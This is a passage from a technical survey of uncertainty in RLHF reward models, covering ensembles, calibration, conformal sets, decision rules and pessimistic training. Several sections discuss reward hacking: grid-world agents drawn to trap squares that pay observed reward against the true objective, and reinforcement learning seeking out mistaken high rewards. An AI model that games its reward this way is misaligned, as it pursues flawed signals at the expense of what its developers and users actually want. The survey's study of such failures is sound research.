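*RewardUQ* tries to prevent this in its ensembles by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. This pushes rewards towards an average of zero. Full centring would give both models scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The researchers call this a crucial step that others often overlook, but the penalty is weak, and their tuning switched it off for some starting models.

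It is safer to calculate the gap between the rewards for A and B within each model, then measure how much that gap varies across the ensemble. This treats the ensemble as a set of reward functions, so uncertainty that A and B share cancels out. The Bayesian layer allows the same correction. It represents a response by a list of features $z$ and calculates $u$ as $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where $H^{-1}$ describes the uncertainty about the weights. Replacing $z$ with $z_A-z_B$ gives the uncertainty of the gap.

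The standard deviation of a gap is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard deviations, so using separate intervals can only widen the bounds. Wider bounds are harder to violate, so an offset can improve the calibration error for bounds while making the bounds less useful.

### What an ensemble cannot recover

Even with the offset corrected, an ensemble's spread would not measure indecision. Suppose the 100 annotators had to choose, and their votes split 60 to 40. If a developer repeatedly resamples those votes and fits a model to each sample, the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 10,000 votes split in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005.

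Saravanan and colleagues proved that a 60 to 40 split fits any undecided share from zero to 80%, so these numbers would be the same however many annotators had tossed a coin. An ensemble is trained only on the votes, so its spread measures how much the fitted models vary. That variation depends on the amount of data, the random starting weights and how each network generalises. It would shrink towards zero as votes accumulated, but if 30% of answers were undecided, the range they left open would stay 0.30 wide.

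Some reward models predict a noise level along with each reward, but the votes on a pair can't show whether that level is right. *RewardUQ* explains that such noise flattens the logistic curve, so very noisy rewards give probabilities close to 0.5. For example, a reward gap of 1 with a noise standard deviation of about 3.6 predicts that 60% will prefer A, and so does a gap of 0.405 with no noise. The votes on that pair fit both equally well. The predicted noise level must therefore come from other pairs and from assumptions about how noise varies between them, and no undecided answers were recorded for those pairs either.

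### Ensembles that match disagreement

An ensemble can represent disagreement between people if the training data contain several judgments of each pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward function in the ensemble a weight. They call the ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who do. In the running example, functions with 64.3% of the weight should rank A above B, matching A's share of the 70 decided votes.

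A fairly small ensemble is enough for good calibration. If we pick k annotators at random and give each a reward function that reproduces their preferences, the share of functions that rank one response above another is like a poll of k people. Its average squared error is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share among all annotators, and this is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 functions must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less. The argument doesn't identify that ensemble, and Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard, even for a single prompt.

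Their practical method adds one reward model at a time. Each new model learns from the earlier ones' errors, and the method then adjusts all the weights. They built ensembles of up to eight models from Llama 3 8B on four datasets of 3,217 to 263,256 pairs, with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair. In the largest dataset, the ten "annotators" were reward models. Even ensembles of two to four models often had a lower squared error on new prompts than the lowest error possible for a single reward model that always picks the same winner for a pair.

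That comparison is too easy because Halpern and colleagues did not include an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On the running example's decided votes, a single model that always picks A has a squared error of 0.357², or 0.13, but a Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.643 for the pair and have no error. Their ensembles add a set of viewpoints that each rank all responses consistently. These viewpoints do differ, with rank correlations between members ranging from −0.33 to 0.69 on one dataset, where 1 means identical rankings. But they need not correspond to real groups of people, because many mixtures of opinions produce the same vote shares.

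A small number of annotators also limits the test. If the true share is 0.643 and only four people judge the pair, the share observed in their votes has an average squared error of 0.057, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have this much error. This error is the same for every ensemble, so it does not affect which one looks best, but it makes the raw figure hard to interpret.

Halpern and colleagues' definition of pairwise calibration leaves out indecision. They assume that people and reward functions always prefer one response, and they dropped tied answers from one of the datasets. If 45 annotators vote for A and 25 for B, the target share of reward functions preferring A is 0.643, whether another 30 annotators were undecided or none were. To include those 30, each reward function would need to abstain when its rewards for the two responses differ by less than some threshold, and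 the share of functions that abstain would have to match the share of people who are undecided.

### Calibration beyond pairs

Best-of-N sampling picks one response from many, so a developer may want calibrated probabilities that each response is the best of its group. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove by example in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration on pairs does not guarantee this. In their example, all six rankings of responses A, B and C are equally common, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 each to "A, B, C" and "C, B, A", and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then 0.5, which is correct, but the model gives B only a 17% chance of being best, when the true figure is 33%.

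Thies and colleagues also tested established ranking methods on real data, including 602 rankings of films. The method that learned a separate probability for each pair was the best calibrated on pairs. When they converted its pairwise probabilities into one score per item, calibration became poor. A reward model has the same restriction because it gives each response only one score.

They then measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt in the categories they used has four responses, one of them right. They converted each model's four rewards into probabilities that each response was the best, and calculated the calibration error with ten bins. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in those for mathematics and following precise instructions.

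The printed formula divides each raw reward by the sum of the four, which may affect these results. With rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first response gets 0.50, but adding 10 to every reward reduces this to 0.28. Exponentiating the rewards first, as a Bradley-Terry model requires, gives 0.71 in both cases. The error may be only in the notation, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, some of the apparent miscalibration is another form of the offset problem.

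Thies and colleagues left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers are correct, because their test needs one best response. They also warn that calibration error becomes less informative as the number of outcomes grows. Fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings, so nearly every predicted probability is close to zero, and the error is close to zero even for a bad model. They recommend checking pairs first and moving to longer rankings only if the error on pairs is acceptable.

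### Conformal intervals for rewards

*Conformal prediction* widens or narrows a model's intervals until they cover a chosen share of held-out cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models that learn from ratings of single responses. For each response, the model predicts a series of quantiles, such as the ratings that 5%, 10% and 15% of similar responses would fall below. The quantiles divide the scale into segments that should each contain the same share of ratings.

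The researchers hold back 20% of the training data for calibration. For each held-out response, they count the neighbouring segments needed to reach the actual rating, always using the shortest run. With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest count. If that count is 14, the interval for every new response is its shortest run of 14 segments. The interval is narrower where the model predicts similar ratings.

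If new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, at least 90% of ratings will fall inside the intervals on average, however poor the underlying model is. But coverage can vary widely between prompts. It could be 100% on three quarters of them and 60% on the rest, and still average 90%. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also approaches the target for individual responses, but only as the calibration data grows without limit and the quantile estimates become accurate.

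The researchers tested the method on three datasets with ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. For each method compared, they ranked the test responses by the method's uncertainty and measured the average error of its predicted ratings on the half with lower uncertainty.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
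| HelpSteer | 0.595 | 0.458 | 0.423 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.832 | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.206 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

These results show that the intervals are good at sorting reliable predictions from unreliable ones, but not that they have the right width. Making every interval ten times as wide would leave the order and the table unchanged. Measuring coverage and average width would check the theory more directly.

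Ratings avoid the offset problem, because a rating of 3 means the same in every model. But if the interval for each rating misses 10% of the time, an interval for the gap between two ratings, built from both, could miss up to 20% of the time. Ratings also do not record indecision, because someone may rate two responses confidently and still be unable to choose between them.

### Conformal sets of vote shares

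The method that comes closest to testing indecision applies conformal prediction to whole distributions of answers. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, by Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, labels each case with the shares of annotators who gave each answer. A model predicts the shares for a new case, and the method returns all distributions close enough to the prediction. Held-out cases determine how close is enough. At a 90% target, the returned set contains the actual distribution at least 90% of the time. The paper uses distributions because earlier work had shown that learning from one label per case gives biased estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

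They tested mainly on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which several annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data and several coverage targets, and report that the sets reached those targets. They measured a set's width as the share of all possible distributions it contains. The table shows three of their examples at an 80% target.

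| How the method measures closeness | First example | Second example | Third example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| Linear score | 36% | 41% | 34% |
| Likelihood under a predicted distribution over distributions | 6% | 47% | 8% |

The last method adapts the set most to each case because it trains the model to estimate the uncertainty in its predicted shares. The set can then be small for an easy case and large for a hard one. The other methods include everything within the same distance of the prediction in every case.

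The linear score multiplies each share in a candidate distribution by the model's matching predicted probability and adds the products. The resulting set includes every distribution whose total is high enough. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove that sets based on linear scores of this kind are closed and convex. They are therefore credal sets in the strict sense, and they have a guaranteed rate of coverage.

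Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for "A is better", 0.2 for "B is better" and 0.3 for "undecided", and the cut-off is 0.33. The shares in the running example give a weighted total of 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.365, which is above the cut-off, so the set contains them. It also contains the distribution in which everyone prefers A, whose total is 0.5. A linear total is always highest when all the weight is on the answer with the highest predicted probability. Any such set that isn't empty therefore includes a unanimous distribution, even when the data clearly show that annotators are divided or undecided.

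The coverage guarantee also applies to the shares the annotators produced, which may be far from the whole population's shares when there are few annotators. Caprio and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes the same annotators label the calibration data and the new case. Javanmardi and colleagues expect noisy shares to make the sets somewhat too wide rather than too narrow, and they prove a correction for bounded noise. If noise changes the closeness score by less than a given tolerance in 95% of cases, a developer can get 90% coverage of the true shares by calibrating for 94.7% and then relaxing the cut-off by that tolerance.

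Neither paper deals with reward models, but their methods need only a set of possible answers. A developer could use "A", "B" and "undecided" as the answers and label the running example's pair 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The predicted share for "undecided" would then show how much indecision to expect, and the size of the predicted set of probabilities would show how uncertain all three shares are, whereas a single interval mixes the two.

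### A test protocol

Properly testing a reward model's probability bounds requires held-out pairs of responses, many judgments of each pair, and an option for annotators to say they are undecided. The test below is for a model that gives a lower and an upper probability that response A is better than response B.

1. Set aside 100 prompts that do not appear in the training data, with two responses each. Choose the pairs at random, since picking pairs with clear winners would remove the indecision. Include responses from the language model that the reward model will steer, because calibration on one kind of response may not carry over to another.
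2. Have 100 annotators judge each pair with the answers "A", "B" and "cannot decide". Have another 100 judge it without the undecided option. Ask some of the first group again a few days later, to see how stable the undecided answers are.
3. Decide in advance what the bounds should predict. For an interval label, the lower bound is the share who answer "A", and the upper bound is 1 minus the share who answer "B". The forced-choice share should lie between them.
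4. Report coverage, which is the percentage of pairs whose forced-choice share falls inside the bounds, together with the average width.

This takes 20,000 judgments. The number per pair matters because correct bounds can look wrong when there are few judgments. Suppose the bounds are 0.45 and 0.75 and the true forced-choice share is 0.60. With 25 judgments, the observed share would fall outside the bounds by chance about 15% of the time. With 100, it would fall outside about 0.2% of the time. The precision of the coverage figure depends on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, an observed coverage of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

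A developer can also combine the results into a single penalty by adding the squared errors of the two bounds. As in training a model with two outputs, an undecided answer counts as 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper. The table applies this to the running example, assuming the second group splits 66 to 34.

| Stated bounds | Covers the forced-choice share? | Width | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
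| 0 to 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| 0.27 to 0.95, from the offset example | Yes | 0.68 | 0.509 |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.435 |
| 0.60 for both | No | 0 | 0.480 |

Three of the four cover the share, and the narrowest of the three has the lowest penalty. Bounds of 0 and 1 no longer pass, and a single number is penalized for leaving out the undecided answers.

Average width can still mislead, because a model that stated bounds 0.30 apart for every pair would have the right average width on a dataset with 30% undecided answers. The developer should also compare each pair's width with its undecided share, and report coverage separately for pairs with low and high indecision.

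Finally, it helps to train the same reward model on a quarter of the data and repeat the test. If the bounds are much wider than with all the data, the extra width came from a lack of evidence, and more judgments will narrow the bounds further. Width caused by indecision should stay the same with less data and be greater where the undecided share is greater.

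## Choosing responses and training with uncertain rewards

A reward model can output a range of rewards, but a chatbot still has to send one response. A developer who keeps a set of reward functions therefore needs a rule for using the set to choose that response.

In the example of the user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating, response A urges them to see a doctor, B tells them to relax and get some sleep, and C gives general information about tiredness without recommending either. Suppose two reward functions are admissible.

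| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution matters most | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Peace of mind matters most | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) compares three decision rules on bets with these payoffs. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also covers interval dominance, the most lenient of the four rules below.

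- **Interval dominance** rules out a response if another response's lowest reward is above its highest. A and B both range from 0 to 1 and C is always 0.4, so all three stay.
- **Maximality** rules out a response if some other response scores higher under every function. A beats C under the first function and loses to it under the second, so all three stay again.
- **E-admissibility** keeps a response only if it scores best under at least one function. A and B pass and C fails.
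- **The worst-case rule**, or Gamma-maximin, picks the response with the highest minimum. C's minimum is 0.4 and the others' is 0, so it picks C, which neither function ranks first.

The first two rules differ on A−, a version of A with a misspelt name that scores 0.1 less under both functions. Maximality drops A− because A scores higher under both functions. Interval dominance keeps it because its range, −0.1 to 0.9, overlaps A's range, 0 to 1. *RewardUQ* uses interval dominance when it counts a prediction as confident only if two reward intervals do not overlap.

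E-admissibility drops C only because its score of 0.4 is so low. If the set also contains every weighted average of the two functions, with weight w on the one that favors A, then A scores w and B scores 1 − w, so one of them always scores at least 0.5. A compromise that scored 0.6 under both functions would beat A and B under an equal weighting, so E-admissibility would keep it.

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. Those three rules keep fewer options as the set of probabilities narrows, but they may still leave several. The worst-case rule usually gives a single option even in complete ignorance, which is convenient for software, but the result doesn't show that ignorance. Avoiding sure loss doesn't help a developer choose between maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule, since Schervish and colleagues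 show that all three avoid it.

### A random mix beats the compromise

Language models generate text partly at random, so a developer can also consider a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time. This mix has an average score of 0.5 under both functions, compared with 0.4 for C. Once the mix is available, C is no longer acceptable under maximality, and the mix is the best option under the worst-case rule. Peter Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always allow the same options when those options include every random mix and the set of probabilities is closed and convex.

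Each user still receives either A or B, and one of the functions scores that response 0. The average is a fair summary only if a good answer for one user can make up for a bad answer for another. That trade-off seems acceptable when A and B are two styles of recipe, but less so when a 0 means a missed illness.

The mix also exposes a weakness in a common method of worst-case training, which gives each response the lowest reward that any function assigns it. Suppose a language model starts out writing A, B and C equally often, and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1.

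| Reward used in training | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score under either function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two functions | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Lowest reward for each response | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.40 |

Training on each response's lowest reward makes even the worst case worse, because it treats A and B as if both could be worth 0 at once, although neither reward function gives both a 0. Calculating the policy's average score under each function first, and then taking the minimum, avoids this. In this example, it leads to the same policy as training on the average reward.

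### Where zero is matters

The worst-case rule also depends on the offsets between reward functions, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine. If we add 1 to every reward in the first function, the lowest rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C, so the rule picks B. Maximality and E-admissibility compare responses within each function, so the offsets don't affect them.

A developer can remove the offset by subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt from every reward, but the worst-case rule then favours the reference when undecided answers leave the order of the responses open. In the running example, with 30 undecided answers, the reward of A minus the reward of B could be anywhere from −0.201 to 1.099. If B is the reference, A's worst case is −0.201 and the rule selects B, whereas if A is the reference, B's worst case is −1.099 and the rule selects A.

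### Penalties for uncertainty

Most training methods only approximate these rules.

| Training method | Closest decision rule | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a multiple of the uncertainty | Between the average and the worst case | C wins if the multiple exceeds 0.2 standard deviations |
| Use the lowest reward | Worst case | C wins |
| Filter out pairs whose order is uncertain | Maximality | No pair is left to train on |
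| Defer to a person | Maximality or E-admissibility | A person chooses among the responses that remain |

Filtering is the simplest method to add to an existing pipeline, but it would discard the running example, including its lean towards A, because the interval from 0.45 to 0.75 includes 0.5.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the first two methods from one formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with some probability distribution. An imaginary adversary may replace that distribution with a less favourable one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The *effective reward* is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

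$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb E\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the effective reward is the average. As β approaches 0, the effective reward becomes the lowest possible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The subtracted term is the usual uncertainty penalty, with its strength set by β.

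The simplification can produce large errors. Suppose A's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25.

| β | Effective reward of A | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.75 |

At a β of 1, A already ranks below C. At 0.1, the simplified penalty puts A below the lowest reward that either function gives it. Hahami and colleagues point out this excess but still recommend the simplified version as a default, because developers rarely have enough reward models to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even an estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

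They also use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two values can differ. A developer should probably set them separately. With β at 0.1, a variance of 3 would give a penalty of 15, while the reward gap in the running example is 0.588. Offsets between the reward models would add to the variance, so the developer should remove them first.

A Bayesian argument that ignores the danger of exploitation leads to the same formula with both minus signs removed, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. At a β of 1, A would then be worth 0.62. The reason for pessimism is therefore that reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, and many of the highest are mistakes. The paper is theoretical and does not test how much the penalty helps.

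### Reward-robust training

An earlier experiment mixed ordinary and worst-case rewards. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a reward model with five output heads, each of which gives a reward and a standard deviation. The *nominal* reward comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the worst-case reward is the lowest of the five. Training maximises

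$$\lambda\times\text{nominal objective}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{worst-case objective}.$$

In their formula, the minimum applies to the policy's average score, which would allow the mix of A and B. But their description of the experiments suggests that they took the minimum separately for each response.

They trained Llama 3 8B with six values of λ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After 800 training steps, average accuracy was higher than with the nominal reward alone, by 2.42 percentage points with λ at 0.4 and by 2.03 points with λ at 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99 and 1.40 points.

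They also found that training on the lowest of the five rewards did better than training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the lowest was slower at first on some tasks but improved steadily, while training on the highest eventually made the language model worse. Training on the average fell in between.

Another of their tests suggests that some of the benefit of pessimism may come from weaker training. They replaced the rewards with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell most when each reward was a single random number, less when it was the lowest of several, and least when every reward was zero. The lowest of five such numbers varies about a third less than a single one, so the language model has less random variation to fit. A developer could weaken training more easily by raising β. The benchmarks measure correct answers, so they don't show whether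 people preferred the responses.

### Variance-aware alignment

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* changes the KL penalty but not the rewards. In ordinary training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same weight for every response. The variance-aware method multiplies that weight by the variance of the response's reward, so the language model moves less where the reward is uncertain.

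The researchers trained three language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, with various sources of reward, in seven combinations. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary method and 80 with the new one for each combination. The two methods' average true rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but the variance between policies was 2.5 to 9 times as large with the ordinary method. The new method lowered the risk of ending up worse than the starting model in every combination. With GPT-2 the risk fell from 29% to 5%. The smallest improvement, in two of the Qwen combinations, was from 29% to 24%.

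Those risks also show that the training achieved little, because ordinary training ended below its starting point in 18 to 48% of cases. The test also favored the method for Qwen and Mistral. An AI judge gave each text a range of ratings to represent a diverse population's views of its aesthetic value. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the "true" reward was the midpoint. The method therefore had the exact noise level of each reward, which a real reward model has to estimate.

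The advantage of weighting by uncertainty depends on some rewards being much more uncertain than others. Narrowing the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10 reduced the ratio of the variances from 4.5 to 1.8. If every pair had the same share of undecided annotators, the weighting would make little difference.

### Discounting by annotator variance

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) divides rewards by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. With the paper's settings, an action's score is

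$$\frac{\text{estimated value}}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

where σ_m is the standard deviation across five value estimates and σ_h is the standard deviation across annotators' ratings. An action with an estimated value of 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 scores 2.

Division makes sense only for positive values. An action worth −5 with the same uncertainty would score −2, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better. Since Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, a developer would have to choose one before using this formula on them.

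The main tests use small grid worlds in which an agent looks for a goal worth 10. Trap squares pay 4 in the observed reward but count against the true objective. On the largest grid, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard method, a reduction of 93.6%. A test on the smallest grid separated the components:

| Version | Trap visits |
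|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimates | 16.2 |
| Both kinds estimated, but no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator variance only | 9 |
| Discounting by model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | About 0 |

Measuring uncertainty therefore achieved little until the agent acted on it. But the researchers simulated the three annotators and made one of them especially erratic at the traps, so annotator variance marked the traps by design.

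It is also unclear whether the agent learned its task. On the smallest grid, its final true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get by taking 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and never reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1, however, would fit an agent that reached the goal in about ten moves. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

### Bland responses and slow learning

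The main objection to training for the worst case is that a chatbot that always sends C avoids terrible advice but never gives very good advice. Yan and colleagues accept that training only for the worst case often leads to "mediocre performance across all situations", so they mix in the nominal reward. In the example, if the nominal function is the one that favours caution, A scores λ and C scores 0.4, so C scores higher only when λ is below 0.4.

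Caution also slows learning. In the grid worlds, the discounting agent held back until about episode 400 of 500. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the downside of caution with a choice between two options that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better-paying option occasionally loses 1,000. One agent assigns a probability to being in a risky world, while the other assigns none and prepares for the worst case.

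| Share of worlds that are risky | Probability the first agent assigns to risk | Median regret, first agent | Median regret, worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best possible policy. Choosing the worse option 99 times would give a regret of 39.6, so in safe worlds the worst-case agent hardly ever took the better one. Its caution helped only when the other agent's probability was badly wrong. The results support caution about painkiller doses, where a mistake can be disastrous and the reward model may be overconfident, but not about the tone of a birthday message.

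Yan and colleagues offer another defence. Most prompts have many good responses, so a language model that wrongly avoids one can find another, while a model that pursues a bad response may keep getting worse. Their argument is plausible for something like a request for a dinner recipe, but less so when only one answer is right.

The best reply depends on why the reward is uncertain. If there are few votes, the penalty shrinks as more arrive, so it slows learning only temporarily. The spread of an ensemble mostly measures this kind of uncertainty. But if annotators are torn between caution and peace of mind, more votes won't narrow the range, and a penalty would permanently steer the language model away from both A and B. For such prompts, the chatbot could ask how long the user has felt tired, or whether they want reassurance or a list of things to rule out.

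Whether to defer to another judge also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues mention a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. This may supply a missing fact about a painkiller, but it doesn't settle which of two values a particular user cares about more.

### One probability and a cut-off

A method that takes much less work uses no sets of probabilities. The developer trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and lets it abstain and ask a person when the predicted probability is close to one half. The cut-off can be based on the losses assigned to a wrong choice and to asking. If these are 1 and 0.4, the model should choose only when its probability of being wrong is below 0.4, so it abstains when the predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

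*Label Ranking with Abstention* explains why this works better with a model of whole rankings than with separate probabilities for each pair. Suppose an ensemble contains three rankings, "A, B, C", "B, C, A" and "C, A, B". Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A. With a cut-off of 0.6, the method would accept all three preferences, which form a cycle. An earlier method removed such cycles by raising the cut-off, then added any comparisons that the remaining ones implied.

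A Bradley-Terry model doesn't need this repair. A cut-off of 0.6 requires a reward gap of more than 0.405. If A leads B and B leads C by more than that, A leads C by more than 0.81, so the comparisons stay consistent. In experiments, this approach offered a wider range of trade-offs between ranking many pairs and making few mistakes than the earlier method, and it often made fewer mistakes as well.

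For best-of-N sampling, a cut-off is often sufficient when the reward model was trained on many similar responses, its probabilities are calibrated, and the developer would handle every close call the same way, such as by asking a person or sending either response. A set of probabilities would then add work without changing the choice.

A single probability is not enough when the developer needs to know why a decision is close. The table gives a single probability and bounds for several voting records, both calculated with two imaginary votes, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. The single probability comes from splitting the imaginary votes and the undecided answers evenly.

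| Votes for A, for B, undecided | Single probability | With a cut-off of 0.6 | Bounds | Would more votes narrow the bounds much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500, 0 | 0.500 | Abstain | 0.499 to 0.501 | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.500 | Abstain | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 45, 25, 30 | 0.598 | Abstain | 0.441 to 0.755 | No |
| 667, 333, 0 | 0.667 | Choose A | 0.666 to 0.668 | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 | Choose A | 0.333 to 1 | Yes |

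The cut-off treats the known even split in the first row the same as the complete ignorance in the second. With an even split, the developer can stop collecting votes and perhaps let users choose between the two styles, whereas with complete ignorance, a few votes could settle the question. In the running example, the developer should find out why 30 people couldn't decide, but a probability of 0.598 doesn't show that anyone was undecided.

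The last row is more dangerous because the model doesn't abstain. A network can likewise give a probability of 0.95 to a response unlike anything in its training data. Reinforcement learning tends to find such responses, and a cut-off near one half doesn't prevent this.
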